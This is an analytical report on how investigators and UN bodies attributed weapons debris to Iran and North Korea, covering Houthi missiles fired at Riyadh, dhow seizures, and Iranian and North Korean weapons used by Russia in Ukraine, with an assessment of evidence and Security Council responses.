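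CAR also found from differences between drones that Russia had started building its own version of the Shahed. The two drones CAR examined in July 2023 had the Shahed's general design but lacked an internal airframe structure found in the Iranian-made ones, according to DefenseMirror's *Russia Localizes Production of Iranian Shahed Kamikaze Drones*. They also contained Russian Kometa satellite-navigation modules. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* reports that the modules' serial numbers followed the same pattern as those in other Russian weapons and indicated production in January and February 2023.

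The Kometa modules alone would not have shown that the drones were made in Russia, since a Russian workshop could have fitted them to drones imported from Iran. The differences in the body are stronger evidence, because it is hard to see why anyone would rebuild the body of a finished drone.

Some later drones combine features of both versions. CAR and Hayes say it is not always clear whether Russia or Iran made them, so they refer to "Shahed 136-pattern" drones.

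The starting odds that a drone is Iranian-made have also changed, because Russia can now build hundreds of these drones a day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026). If Russian-made drones outnumber Iranian-made ones in Ukraine by 100 to 1, then evidence that is 50 times as likely if a drone is Iranian-made as if it is Russian-made gives only a 33 per cent probability that the drone is Iranian.

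## How the UN panel on Yemen turned debris into findings against Iran

Comparing a weapon with Iranian models can show that Iran probably made it. To show that somebody broke the embargo on the Houthis, the UN panel on Yemen also had to establish when the weapon arrived and which state had a duty to stop it. The panel did this in most detail in its January 2018 report, S/2018/68.

### The duty in paragraph 14

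The Security Council adopted resolution 2216 on 14 April 2015. Paragraph 14 requires every member state to take the "necessary measures" to stop anyone supplying arms or related equipment, directly or indirectly, to people named on a list or to anyone acting on their behalf in Yemen. The duty covers goods that leave or pass through a state's territory, and goods that its nationals, ships or aircraft supply. The list includes the Houthi leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi. It also included Ali Abdullah Saleh, a former president of Yemen who was allied with the Houthis until December 2017. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen treats the embargo as covering all forces loyal to the authorities in Sana'a, the capital.

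Paragraph 14 binds only states, so it does not bind the Houthis, who are its target, or the companies that sell them parts. It applies to Iran, a member state, even if private traders do the smuggling.

### Two missiles in Riyadh

In 2017, missiles from Yemen began to land near Riyadh, the Saudi capital, which was beyond the range of any missile Yemen was known to have. The Houthis called the new type the Borkan-2H. On 4 November, one came down at Riyadh's international airport, and the Saudi-led coalition closed all land, sea and air routes into Yemen.

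The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen went to Riyadh from 17 to 21 November. Saudi Arabia had gathered debris from four attacks at two military bases, but the panel could fully examine only the missile from 4 November. It saw the rear section of another from 22 July, which the Saudis had recovered from water. It ran out of time with the debris from 19 May and drew no conclusions about it. The missile from 26 July was an older type. The panel returned in December after a fifth attack but could not identify any debris from that missile. Its description of the Borkan-2H therefore comes from one fairly complete missile and part of a second.

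The debris had few useful marks. Three housings for the vanes that steer the missile had a logo cast into the metal, very similar to one on a trade stand of Shahid Bagheri Industries, an Iranian company. A circuit board in a relay box was marked "SHIG 6081", and the panel took "SHIG" to mean Shahid Hemat Industrial Group. Both companies belong to Iran's Aerospace Industries Organization. The panel initially thought the logo was that of the Shahid Bagheri Industrial Group, but Iran denied this in reply to a trace request. The panel then asked about Shahid Bakeri Industries, which may be the same company under another spelling, and had received no answer when it finished the technical annex.

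The missiles' design was better evidence. A liquid-fuelled missile carries its fuel in one tank and an oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn, in another. The panel compared the tank layout and other features of the debris with those of the missiles Yemen already had and of the Iranian Qiam-1.

| Feature | Scud-C and Hwasong-6 | Qiam-1 | Borkan-2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front tank | fuel | oxidiser | oxidiser |
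| Valves | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Tail fins | yes | no | no |
| Body | steel | steel | aluminium alloy |
| Joints between sections | factory welds | factory welds | crude welds |
| Range | about 600 km | 750–800 km | 937–1,043 km (4 November) |

Among the known missiles of this class, only the Qiam-1 and the obsolete Scud-A have the oxidiser in front. The panel concluded that the makers of the Qiam-1 had almost certainly built the Borkan-2H as a lighter version with a longer range.

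The conclusion is plausible, but the panel had some freedom in how it interpreted the evidence. It counted shared features as signs of a common maker, but explained the aluminium body, which the Qiam-1 lacks, as a way to save weight. It also had no Qiam-1 to take apart, so it relied on published pictures and descriptions and marked two internal features as unknown.

The estimate of the warhead's size is less reliable. The panel calculated from the crater at the airport that about 45 kilograms of explosive had gone off, compared this with the Qiam-1's reported 750-kilogram warhead, and inferred that the designers had shrunk it. But a warhead's weight includes its casing, and the explosive may not have detonated completely.

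### Could it have been an old Scud?

Yemen had at least 18 Scud-B missiles in 2004 and bought 90 Hwasong-6 missiles, a North Korean version of the Scud-C, during that decade. The coalition claimed to have destroyed these stocks in 2015, but the panel called that claim inaccurate. In March 2017 a Houthi spokesman said that Yemeni specialists were repairing and modifying damaged missiles. If they could modify an old Scud to reach Riyadh, a missile attack on the city would not by itself show that anyone had broken the embargo.

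The panel accepted that the Houthis were modifying Scuds. The missile from 26 July had flown 668 kilometres towards the Saudi city of Taif, about 11 per cent further than the normal maximum. Somebody had replaced its steel air bottles with lighter ones made by an American company, which could not trace them because it mass-produced them without serial numbers. The panel therefore had an example of what a Yemeni upgrade probably looked like, and its tanks were still the normal Scud size.

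A missile needs much more than 11 per cent extra range to reach Riyadh. The panel concluded that no saving in weight or increase in engine power could make up the difference. Reversing the tanks would also move the missile's centre of gravity, so the engineers would have needed complex modelling and many test flights. The panel did not rule out that the Borkan-2H contained some Scud parts.

The range depends on the launch site, which the panel got from Saudi Arabia. Data from the Patriot air-defence system gave a flight of 1,043 kilometres on 4 November, while a separate early-warning system put the launch further north and the distance at 937 kilometres. The panel drew a line through the four places where debris fell and found that it passed through the launch site given by the Patriot data, which supports the direction of the flight but not its distance. The panel dismissed the possibility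 of a secret launch from much closer because there were so many Saudi troops along the route.

The panel could not verify the flight paths of the other missiles, and its figures for them are inconsistent. For the attack of 19 May, one table gives a range of 965 kilometres and another gives 838. The published coordinates fit the lower figure, but even 838 kilometres is well beyond the range of a modified Scud.

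### Dating the transfer

The only date the panel reported from the missile was "2009", stamped on a part of the guidance unit. By the dating rule, that shows only that the missile was finished in 2009 or later, so it could have reached Yemen before the embargo began in 2015. The panel therefore went through the earlier periods in which it could have arrived and argued against each.

Saleh was president until February 2012. The panel thought Iran would almost certainly not have given him an advanced missile that it had put into service only in 2010. It found no evidence of a delivery under his successor, Abdrabuh Mansur Hadi. The remaining possibility was a delivery in the nine weeks between 20 January 2015, when the Houthis took control, and 26 March, when the coalition began bombing. The panel argued that if the Houthis had received such missiles then, they would have fired them at Saudi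 Arabia immediately, but the first launch that may have been of the new type was in October 2016.

The welds suggested that the missiles were delivered after the blockade began. Each section had factory welds and sprayed paint, but the welds joining the sections were crude and had been painted over with a brush. The panel inferred that the missiles had arrived in pieces. A complete missile needs a crate about 12 metres long, while the largest section fits in a 4-metre crate, which is much easier to smuggle past a blockade. Before the blockade, there would have been less reason to take a missile apart.

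The panel concluded from this that the sections had "almost certainly" arrived in violation of the embargo. That seems too confident. If there was a 5 per cent chance that the sections arrived in each of the three earlier periods, the chance that they arrived before the embargo would be 15 per cent. The panel also left out the 19 days between the first air strikes and the resolution. The Houthis could also have received the sections early and taken a year and a half to learn how to assemble and fire them.

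UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more cautious. In June 2018 he told the Council that Iran had made some components of five missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but that UN officials could not determine when they had reached Yemen, according to The Jordan Times' *UN panel finds further evidence of Iran link to Yemen missiles* (2018).

The panel had better dates for the Qasef-1 drones. A South Korean manufacturer had supplied a servo motor to Tehran Hobby, an Iranian company, in mid-2015. Another manufacturer had sold a voltage converter to the Iranian company Arman Optimized Systems. In August 2015 Arman began having its orders delivered to a logistics company in Hong Kong and paid for them from a Hong Kong bank. If those parts went to Iran after April 2015, the drones containing them must have left Iran after the embargo began. A delivery record is more useful than a date code because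 it also shows where the part was delivered.

However, the panel's table of traced parts has no serial or lot number for either component. The manufacturers may have used numbers that the panel did not print. If they knew only the model, they could have shown that Iranian companies bought parts of that model, but not these particular parts. The table does give a serial number for a satellite compass from the same type of drone. The Ukrainian manufacturer said it had sold the compass to an Indian company, which denied ever receiving it. The photographs of the drone parts came from Conflict Armament Research, so the panel's conclusions about them are not fully independent of that organisation's.

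The panel also reported on a consignment of pumps, tanks and vessels that Emirati forces captured near Ma'rib in January 2017. Two of the tanks closely resembled those used to store a Scud's oxidiser. Of the 16 components the panel listed, Iranian companies had made two, and foreign manufacturers had supplied another three to Iran. One of those three, a Turkish hydraulic unit, went to Iran in May 2015, a month after the embargo began.

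### The failure-to-prevent finding

The panel wrote that it had "no evidence as to the identity of the supplier", or of any intermediary. It still found Iran in non-compliance with paragraph 14, because Iran had "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent the direct or indirect supply" of the missiles, the storage tanks and the drones. Its stated reason was that Iran had provided no information about any change of custody.

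Finding that Iran failed to prevent the transfer of the missiles required much less evidence than finding that its government sent them, for which the panel would have needed to know who shipped them and on whose orders. The panel needed to establish only that the goods were military equipment, came from Iran, and reached the Houthis after 14 April 2015. In that case, the Iranian state had either sent them or let someone else do so, and the panel treated both as breaches of paragraph 14. It could therefore make the finding without knowing who owned the missiles between the Iranian factory and the debris in Riyadh.

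The panel's finding is weakest on the phrase "necessary measures". A state can guard its factories and borders carefully and still fail to stop a smuggler. On a strict reading, the panel would have to name a measure that Iran should have taken and did not. Instead, it inferred the failure from the fact that the weapons got through and from Iran's lack of an explanation.

That inference is reasonable for the missiles. A state-owned factory is unlikely to lose several 4-metre missile sections without noticing, and Iran did not report a theft. A lawful sale to a third country is not a good explanation either, because UN restrictions then in force barred Iran from exporting arms without the Council's permission. The panel used the same wording for the process equipment, but the inference is weaker there because private traders could have bought the pumps and hoses in Iran and driven them away.

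The panel was stricter about the remote-controlled boats packed with explosives that the Houthis used against ships. The UAE had captured one and shown it to the United States and a private investigative company, but did not give the panel the access it needed. The panel had seen pictures and other people's analysis, but decided that these did not meet its standards of transparency and verification, and made no finding about where the boats' technology came from. It found the UAE in non-compliance for withholding access and for failing to report the seizure to the sanctions committee.

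### Iran's reply and Saudi Arabia's debris

Iran denied arming the Houthis. In a letter to the panel, it said the Borkan missiles were Scuds from Yemen's pre-war arsenal that had been upgraded in Yemen, The Jordan Times reports. The panel inspected debris from 10 missiles in the first half of 2018 and still found a "high probability" that the missiles were made outside Yemen, shipped in sections and assembled by the Houthis.

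The panel had the better argument about the design. Iran's account requires Yemeni engineers, working under bombardment, to have reversed the tanks, more than doubled the number of valves and built new aluminium bodies with factory-quality welds, but then joined the sections badly. Iran's account works better as an objection to the dating. The panel's case for a breach would fail if Yemen had acquired an unusual Scud variant before 2015, though no known record of Yemen's purchases includes one.

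Iran had little time to reply. The panel informed it of the missile finding on 15 December 2017 and sent the report to the sanctions committee 25 days later. The panel visited Iran for further discussions only afterwards, from 15 to 17 January 2018, and attached Iran's response to the published report.

A more serious concern is that the debris came from Saudi Arabia, which was at war with the Houthis and wanted the Council to blame Iran. Saudi authorities had collected almost all of it, and 13 days passed before the panel arrived. No independent observer recorded how it was moved from the ground to the military bases. The Houthis could have offered the panel an intact missile for comparison, but they approved its first request to visit, withdrew the approval 24 hours later, and did not answer two further requests.

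The panel did check some of the evidence itself, visiting four of the impact points from 4 November, where it saw other pieces of the missile. The Saudis said they had found no tail fins, and on the missile from July the panel could see metal covers where a Scud would have fins, with no sign that anybody had removed one. The panel also contradicted its hosts over an early report that a Patriot had shot down the missile of 4 November. It found no marks from an interceptor on the propellant tank and noted the crater at the airport.

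Saudi Arabia could more plausibly have withheld parts that pointed to another supplier than forged the debris, because forgery would have meant building most of an unfamiliar missile. It evidently did not withhold all such parts, because the debris the panel inspected in 2018 included power converters from a Japanese company and parts with Cyrillic markings.

### A test label in Farsi

Weapons seized at sea avoid some of these problems because Saudi Arabia never had custody of them and their seizure shows that they were being shipped after the embargo began.

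On 25 November 2019 an American destroyer, the USS Forrest Sherman, stopped a dhow, a traditional sailing vessel. According to Gibson's *UN report details missiles seized on way to Yemen*, the cargo included a Quds-1 cruise missile, an anti-ship missile and what the panel believed were anti-aircraft missiles of a previously unseen type. The Houthis had presented the Quds-1 as their own product.

This missile was in pieces and had the serial number MC79042. According to the Washington Institute's account of the panel's findings, a Farsi label on its electronics compartment indicated that it had passed a "loop test" at an Iranian facility on 8 February 2019. The seizure came 290 days later. If the label is genuine, the missile was in Iran almost four years after the Council imposed the embargo. Nothing on the Borkan-2H had shown which country it was in on a specific date.

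The serial number added less, because Iran, the party under suspicion, presumably has the factory records that would show who received missile MC79042. Outsiders can use the number only to look for a match, for example on the wreckage of another Quds-1.

The dhow had no flag and had not reached Yemen, so the panel had to infer its destination from the cargo. The United States, an opponent of Iran, held the evidence. In its January 2020 report, the panel did not say whether Iran's government had delivered the new weapons directly, according to Levant News' *Yemen's Houthi militia in possession of new arms*.

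The cargo also contained 20 Dehlavieh anti-tank missiles, Iranian copies of the Russian Kornet. In early 2017 the panel could not tell the two apart with confidence. For its 2018 report it compared examples that a French warship had seized in March 2016, and published the differences as a reference for later investigators. The Kornet has stencilled numbers without labels, while the Dehlavieh has block letters, with "LOT", "DATE" and "S/N" before the figures. The date of the seizure shows that the Dehlavieh in the reference left Iran after the embargo began. Its marking alone would not show this, because it gives only the year 2015, which includes months before the embargo.

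Debris can also weaken a case that the embargo was breached. The Houthis claimed the attack of 14 September 2019 on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais. The panel estimated the maximum range of the drones at 540 to 900 kilometres and that of the Quds-1 missiles at 700 to 800. The plants were at least 1,000 kilometres from Houthi territory, so the panel concluded that the attack had not come from there. The wreckage is evidence about who makes the Quds-1, but it doesn't show that anybody delivered those missiles to the Houthis.

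### The cargoes of 2021

US Navy ships seized weapons from two more dhows in the Arabian Sea in February and May 2021. The panel inspected the May cargo, which consisted of 50 anti-tank missiles and 3,129 guns and grenade launchers. About 85 per cent of the guns and launchers had marks and features consistent with Chinese manufacture, and only 13 per cent appeared to be Iranian. The marks alone did not show that China had sent the shipment. China had told the panel in earlier cases that it had not exported such rifles to Yemen, which leaves open a sale to a third country.

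Other evidence tied the cargo to Iran. Green plastic wrapping around some of the weapons matched wrapping from earlier seizures. The captain of the dhow that the Navy caught in May had been aboard an empty dhow that it released in February after a suspected transfer at sea. Navigation devices from both seized vessels had coordinates near the Iranian port of Jask. The panel cautioned that stored coordinates do not prove that the ship was there. It also never saw the weapons from February, because somebody had reportedly disposed of them.

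The strongest trace involved telescopic sights made in Belarus, found in the fifth seizure since 2018 to include such sights. Belarus told the panel that it had exported them to Iran between June 2016 and April 2018, and that Iran had certified that they were only for its defence ministry and armed forces. The trace was strong because the records came from a government other than Iran's and showed that the sights had reached Iran after the embargo began.

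Iran answered that its military units were using the sights and that it had not re-exported them. Either Belarus had identified the wrong sights or Iran's answer was false. Iran could have resolved this by showing the panel the sights with the serial numbers in question.

On the machine guns and rifle scopes, Iran replied that similarities in markings or technical characteristics "should not lead to conclusions regarding their origin". This is a fair general warning, because factories in many countries make similar guns, but it does not answer an export record for the Belarusian sights.

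The panel described "a common pattern of supply", likely from government stocks, with dhows taking weapons to Yemen and Somalia. Trends MENA's *Houthi rebels continue violating Yemen arms embargo* reports that the panel did not confirm that Iran was directly involved. This was milder than the panel's 2018 conclusion, though the evidence of origin and date was arguably better. One reason may be that some of the weapons end up in Somalia, and the panel could not tell whether they went through Yemen first. The panel's membership had also changed, and only one of the four experts who signed the 2022 report had signed the 2018 report.

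### From missiles to parts

By 2021 the Houthis no longer received much of their arsenal as finished weapons. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2021) found that recent debris from long-range weapons was consistent with a modified Borkan-2H and the Quds-1, but it believed the Houthis were building their drones and explosive boats in Yemen with commercial parts from abroad.

The panel's traces of these parts led to many countries. In November 2020 a Quds cruise missile hit an oil facility in Jeddah. It contained a pressure sensor made by the German company BD Sensors. An Omani company had imported the sensor through China four months before the attack, for a man who claimed to represent a company in Yemen. The panel could not find out where the sensor went next. If it went straight to Yemen, the Houthis had built the missile themselves, though it was commonly thought too complex for them, but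 if it went to another country first, somebody could have assembled the missile there. Earlier sensors of this kind had gone to Iran and Turkey.

Jet engines from the Netherlands ended up in anti-aircraft missiles of the type found on the 2019 dhow. The paperwork listed an aircraft company as the end user, but China told the panel that the company had stopped operating in 2014, three years before the first delivery. Two Hong Kong companies with the same owner had received the engines.

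Failure-to-prevent findings are much harder to make about such parts. Governments repeatedly told the panel that the components were neither weapons nor dual-use goods under their laws. A German sensor or a Japanese outboard motor can pass through four countries, and each may have treated the sale as ordinary trade. In response, the panel urged export and customs authorities to be vigilant. In 2018 it had argued that even hobby drones count as military equipment under paragraph 14 if somebody uses them for military purposes, but a customs officer usually cannot know in advance how a drone will be used.

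The panel continued to focus on smuggling from Iran, and in 2023 it called for greater efforts to stop it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts Urge Intensifying Efforts to Combat Smuggling of Iranian Arms*. Levant News' *UN Report* (2024) describes a finding that six ships had entered Houthi-controlled ports without clearance from the UN's inspection mechanism. Avoiding inspection is suspicious, but it does not show what the ships carried. The panel wrote its 2025 report without an arms expert. The report had more than 100 annexes and covered new smuggling trends, according to the Sana'a Center's *UNSC Considers PoE Report Findings Ahead of Yemen Sanctions Vote*.

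In its findings for 2026, the panel found that the Houthis were expanding their manufacture and assembly of weapons with commercial components and technology, according to Khabar (2026), a Yemeni news agency hostile to them. More than 80 per cent of the goods intercepted on their way to the Houthis in 2024 and 2025 were materials for making weapons, according to a Century Foundation database cited in EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly*. This also suggests local production, though seized goods may not be typical of those that get through.

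### What the Security Council did

The UN released the finding against Iran on 15 February 2018. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, said in a statement that day that it validated American concerns, according to Iran Watch's *Ambassador Haley on the Release of a U.N. Report Identifying Iranian Violations* (2018). Britain drafted a resolution that would have renewed the sanctions and expressed concern about the finding.

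Russia vetoed the draft resolution on 26 February 2018. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, Bolivia joined Russia in voting against, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. Russia objected to what it called uncorroborated conclusions. The Council then unanimously adopted a Russian text, resolution 2402, which renewed the sanctions without mentioning Iran. The panel's finding stood, but the Council took no action on it. Better tracing might have answered Russia's stated objection, but Russia could still have vetoed the draft.

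Two years later, a former member of the panel wrote for the Sana'a Center that the Council's approach was largely the same as in 2015, and that a lack of information was not the reason. When the Council renewed the sanctions in 2025, France regretted that the text left out earlier proposals for tighter control of dual-use components and for new measures to stop ships, according to the United Nations' *10044th Meeting (PM)*.

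Xinhua reports that the Security Council unanimously passed its latest renewal, resolution 2837, in November 2026 and asked the panel for its next final report by 15 October 2027. *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production* (Kossaify, 2026) presents the vote as aimed at the Houthis' arms industry.

Supplies continued after the veto. The Quds-1 with the Farsi label passed its test a year later, and the two dhows with matching cargoes sailed two years after that. In 2026 Bahrain's representative condemned the Houthis' recent use of ballistic missiles against Saudi Arabia, according to the United Nations' *10194th Meeting (AM)*. A launch in 2026 does not prove a recent delivery, because the missile may have been in storage or come from a workshop in Yemen. Investigators would again need dated parts from the debris to distinguish between these possibilities.

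## How UN bodies handled Iranian and North Korean weapons used by Russia

The Houthis, who fired the missiles at Riyadh, were themselves under an embargo. Russia has never been under a UN arms embargo, so the date codes in a Russian-made Kh-101 fired at Kyiv cannot prove that Russia breached one. Russia can still break UN rules by buying weapons abroad, because the Security Council has at various times restricted arms exports from Iran and North Korea and forbidden other states to acquire them. Investigators in Ukraine therefore had to show that a weapon came from Iran or North Korea while a restriction was in force and, to accuse Russia as well, that Russia had acquired it.

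### Did resolution 2231 cover the Shahed?

The Security Council adopted resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015 to endorse a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Paragraph 4 of its annex B required states to get the Council's approval before transferring certain goods to or from Iran. According to *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2022), a half-yearly report by Secretary-General António Guterres, the paragraph covered everything on the list S/2015/546, which includes ballistic missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. It also covered anything else that the state concerned thought could help develop a way to deliver nuclear weapons.

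The same annex also restricted all Iranian arms exports, but that rule expired in October 2020. Ukraine said the drones reached Russia in late August 2022, so its case depended mainly on paragraph 4.

Iran argued that the paragraph restricted only goods that could help to deliver nuclear weapons, and that it had never made or supplied such goods. On that reading, the Council had no authority over the Shahed. But the paragraph covers listed goods "and" goods that a state judges to be dangerous. If listed goods also had to be judged dangerous, the list would be pointless, because Iran could exempt even a ballistic missile by deciding that it had no nuclear use.

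Ukraine's second argument about the Mohajer-6 relied on the resolution's freeze on the assets of Qods Aviation, the drone's alleged manufacturer. This argument did not depend on the drone's range.

Iran's denials were carefully worded. On 26 October 2022 its delegate told the Council that Iran had never given the parties weapons "for use in the Ukraine conflict". Ten days later its foreign minister admitted that Iran had delivered a few drones to Russia before the war. The two statements are compatible, but paragraph 4 had no exception for peacetime transfers. If the drones could fly 300 kilometres and Iran exported them without approval while the rule was in force, the transfer was a breach whatever Russia planned to do with them.

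### An invitation to Kyiv

The Secretary-General's permanent staff, the Secretariat, monitored resolution 2231 in place of a panel of experts. The Council had asked the Secretary-General to report every six months with findings and recommendations. The Secretariat had already examined missile and drone debris in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and had found design features unique to Iran's Qiam missile in some of the debris.

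On 14 October 2022 Ukraine invited UN experts to inspect the drones it had recovered. A week later the United States asked for an investigation, and France, Germany and Britain said they would welcome one. Russia objected the same day, arguing that the Western states were breaking Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars governments from trying to influence UN staff, and that the Secretariat had no mandate to investigate (Security Council Report, *Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, 2022). Iran's UN mission (2022) wrote that Ukraine's invitation "lacks any legal foundation".

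The Council debated this on 26 October. The United Nations' *Member States Must Respect Exclusively International Character of Secretary-General, Secretariat Staff Responsibilities* records the American reply that a request is not an instruction. This largely answers the Article 100 argument, since Russia itself had asked Guterres in August to investigate killings at a prison in eastern Ukraine, and he had decided to send a fact-finding mission.

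Russia's argument about the mandate was stronger, and it was consistent: a Russian diplomat had objected to the Secretariat's inspections in June 2022, before the alleged drone deliveries. The Council's procedural note, S/2016/44, calls for reports and doesn't mention investigations. But it also provides for findings, and officials can hardly make findings about debris without examining it. The UN's chief lawyer, Miguel de Serpa Soares, did not rule on the trip to Kyiv. He said the Secretariat would keep preparing its reports as before unless the Council gave it further guidance. Its earlier work had included inspections at the invitation of governments, so his statement did not prevent another.

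The officials did not go to Kyiv, but that same month they examined cruise missile parts in Britain that the Royal Navy had seized from two small boats south of Iran. They found production dates from August 2020 to November 2021 on three of the five jet engines, and one manufacturer told them it had exported two pressure sensors in early 2020. In December, Guterres wrote only that the Secretariat was "examining the available information" about the drones in Ukraine. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) attributes the lack of a finding to Russian pressure.

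By June 2023 the Secretariat had less excuse. Britain had told the Secretariat that it held two of the drones on loan from Ukraine, so officials could see one without travelling to a war zone. Ukraine had also sent its own analysis, comparing an engine, a servo motor and other parts with those of Iranian drones. Guterres noted in a footnote to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2023) that one of the parts compared, a "Model V9" gyroscope, was a type his own officials had found in the drones that attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019, but he still drew no conclusion.

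The American ambassador called this an "inexplicable lapse". Her Russian counterpart, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the Secretariat could make only "voluntary inquiries upon an invitation" from certain states, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Urge UN Investigation of Iran Drone Sales*. Ukraine had been inviting the Secretariat for almost nine months, but Council members still voted that July on whether Ukraine could take part in their meeting, according to the United Nations' *Negotiations Stall While Iran’s Uranium Stockpiles Increase, Security Council Told*.

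In October 2023 Secretariat officials finally saw some of the debris at a briefing that Britain and the United States organised. It was displayed with the remains of drones from the attack in northern Iraq that Iran had claimed. Guterres's report that December, the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2023), describes the briefing but again contains no finding about who made the drones.

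In the same December report, the officials firmly concluded that a cruise missile that hit an oil terminal in Yemen was Iranian. They had accepted the Yemeni government's invitation and compared the debris with earlier finds. Two antennas on a missile that Iran had just put on public display were also identical to antennas from a British seizure, which further supported the finding. The evidence on the Shaheds, which included an Iranian company's name on the engines, was at least as good. The most likely reason for the different result is that a finding on the Shaheds would have implicated Russia, a permanent member of the Council.

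### A new part can now weaken the case

The restrictions in paragraph 4 expired on 18 October 2023. Almost two years later, on 28 September 2025, older UN sanctions on Iran came back into force after France, Germany and Britain used the "snapback" procedure in resolution 2231. One of them, resolution 1747 of 2007, forbids Iran to export any arms and other states to buy them. Russia and China do not accept that these sanctions returned. The rule for an Iranian drone on its way to Russia therefore depends on when it left Iran:

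| Date of export | UN rule |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to 18 October 2020 | Council approval needed for all arms |
| then until 18 October 2023 | Council approval needed for drones with a range of 300 km or more |
| then until 27 September 2025 | no UN restriction |
| since 28 September 2025 | ban on all arms exports, which Russia and China reject |

A recent component strengthened the case for a breach in Yemen, but it can weaken the case when found in an Iranian drone that came down in Ukraine in 2024. If the newest part dates from November 2023, the finished drone must have left Iran after the restrictions expired. To show a breach, an investigator would need evidence that the drone left earlier, and an old date code would not be enough. For drones that fell in 2022, the recovery date is enough to show that they left Iran before the restrictions expired.

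The Secretariat soon faced this problem when Israel alleged that the missiles and drones the Houthis fired at it in October and November 2023 had left Iran before 18 October. Secretariat officials thought the weapons resembled earlier ones of Iranian origin, but could not determine where the weapons fired at Israel had come from or when they had left.

The restored sanctions do not retroactively make the 2024 exports unlawful. They also have little effect on the Shahed-type drones that Russia now builds itself, although Iranian parts for them may count as "related materiel" under resolution 1747.

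### The missile that struck Kharkiv

The rules on North Korea are simpler. Resolutions 1718, 1874 and 2270 ban it from exporting arms of any kind and ban all other states from buying them. The ban has no minimum range and no expiry date. Dating a missile also matters much less, because the embargo began in 2006 and North Korea first tested this type in 2019.

The missile hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. RFE/RL's *Did Russia Fire North Korean Missiles At Ukraine?* reports that the regional governor, Oleh Synehubov, said somebody had erased the markings. But when Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined the rocket motor and the tail on 10 and 11 January, it found a handwritten Korean character on a barometer and the number "112" on several parts.

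The missile looks much like Russia's Iskander. *Ukraine's Defence Ministry reveals details of North Korean ballistic missiles* (Konyk, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the ministry called it a modified version of early Iskander prototypes. A general resemblance to either missile was therefore useless as evidence, so investigators looked for details that differed between the two. The table combines CAR's observations with later ones by UN experts.

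| Feature | Kharkiv missile | Iskander |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the tail | 110 cm | about 95 cm |
| Steering units at the base | trapezoidal | rounded |
| Other fittings at the base | none | often decoy launchers and small thrusters |
| Marks | Korean character, "112" | "9M723" |

CAR also compared the wreckage with North Korea's own pictures of the February 11 factory. Both showed 20 bolts around the central disc at the front of the motor. This is better evidence than the Korean character, which anyone could have added by hand. CAR concluded that the missile was North Korean and probably a KN-23 or KN-24, but too little of it was left to tell which.

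Conflict Armament Research (CAR) could not tell at first whether "112" stood for the factory, which takes its name from 11 February, or for the year 2023, which is year 112 in North Korea's calendar. Two steering units in a missile from August 2024 had the number "113", according to CAR's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024). A number that stood for the factory would not go up by one each year, so it almost certainly stands for the year.

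The electronics were mostly in the navigation system. Conflict Armament Research linked 75 per cent of the more than 290 foreign components to American companies, 16 per cent to European ones and 9 per cent to Asian ones, based on brands that the manufacturers had not yet confirmed. Only half of the components had a readable date code. More than three quarters of those codes were from 2021 to 2023, so somewhat more than a third of all the components are known to date from those years.

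These parts are evidence of a separate breach, because Resolution 1718 also forbids states from supplying goods for North Korea's missile programme, and someone was still doing so in 2023. But the published records trace the parts no further than wholesalers in China, so the brands and dates do not identify the supplier.

### What the UN experts could confirm

The North Korea sanctions, unlike resolution 2231, had a panel of experts, and the panel accepted Ukraine's invitation. Three of its members inspected the wreckage in Kyiv from 17 to 19 April 2024, less than two weeks before the panel's mandate expired.

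The experts repeated much of CAR's work with their own measurements and photographs. Sue and colleagues, two of whom were on the trip, report that the team counted 45 bolts around the engine nozzle and found the same arrangement in North Korean factory pictures. They also looked for signs that the missile was Russian, such as Cyrillic script, and found none.

They also recorded longer numbers than CAR had published. The front of the engine was marked "1120901", which would mean 1 September 2023. The panel had read "102 1 4" the same way in an earlier case, as 4 January 2013. If this reading is right, the missile was at most 123 days old when it hit Kharkiv. CAR's date codes had shown only that it was assembled in March 2023 or later.

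The wreckage had changed slightly since CAR saw it in January. Parts of the motor were cleaner, and a damaged piece of the rim had broken off or been removed. These changes hardly affect a count of the bolts, but they show why the earlier photographs were useful.

The experts sent their report to the sanctions committee on 25 April, and Reuters' *Exclusive-UN experts say North Korea missile landed in Ukraine's Kharkiv* (2024) quotes from it. They concluded that the debris came from a North Korean Hwasong-11, the series that includes the KN-23 and KN-24, and that it violated the embargo on North Korea. They could reach that second conclusion without knowing who had fired the missile, because a missile built in North Korea that lands in Ukraine must have left North Korea.

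The case against Russia depended on who had fired the missile. Reuters reports that the experts could not independently confirm who launched it or from where. Flight path data from Ukraine indicated a launch from inside Russia. The experts wrote that if Russian forces controlled the missile there, Russian nationals had "probably" procured it, which would also be a violation.

The experts were cautious, since it is hard to think of anyone but Russia who could have launched a ballistic missile at Kharkiv from Russian territory. But they had no radar records of their own, and the only flight data came from Ukraine, a party to the war. In one passage of their 2026 article, Sue and colleagues drop the condition about Russian control and call the launch a Russian violation. That may well be true, but they report no new evidence about who fired the missile.

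The article also says that foreign components the experts saw in Kyiv dated from as late as 2024, which appears to be a mistake. A North Korean missile that landed on 2 January 2024 can't have contained such parts, so the date presumably comes from missiles that CAR examined later.

Russia attacked the inspectors rather than their measurements. Nebenzia called the report "classic made-to-order material" and pointed out that the inspectors came from Britain, South Korea and Japan. A UN source told the Russian news agency TASS that "core specialists" had not prepared it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *UN experts say debris from North Korean missile found in Ukraine* (2024). This criticism may be partly right, because the panel's ballistic-missile expert advised the team but does not seem to have gone to Kyiv. However, measuring a tail or counting bolts does not require a missile engineer,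 and critics can compare the published photographs.

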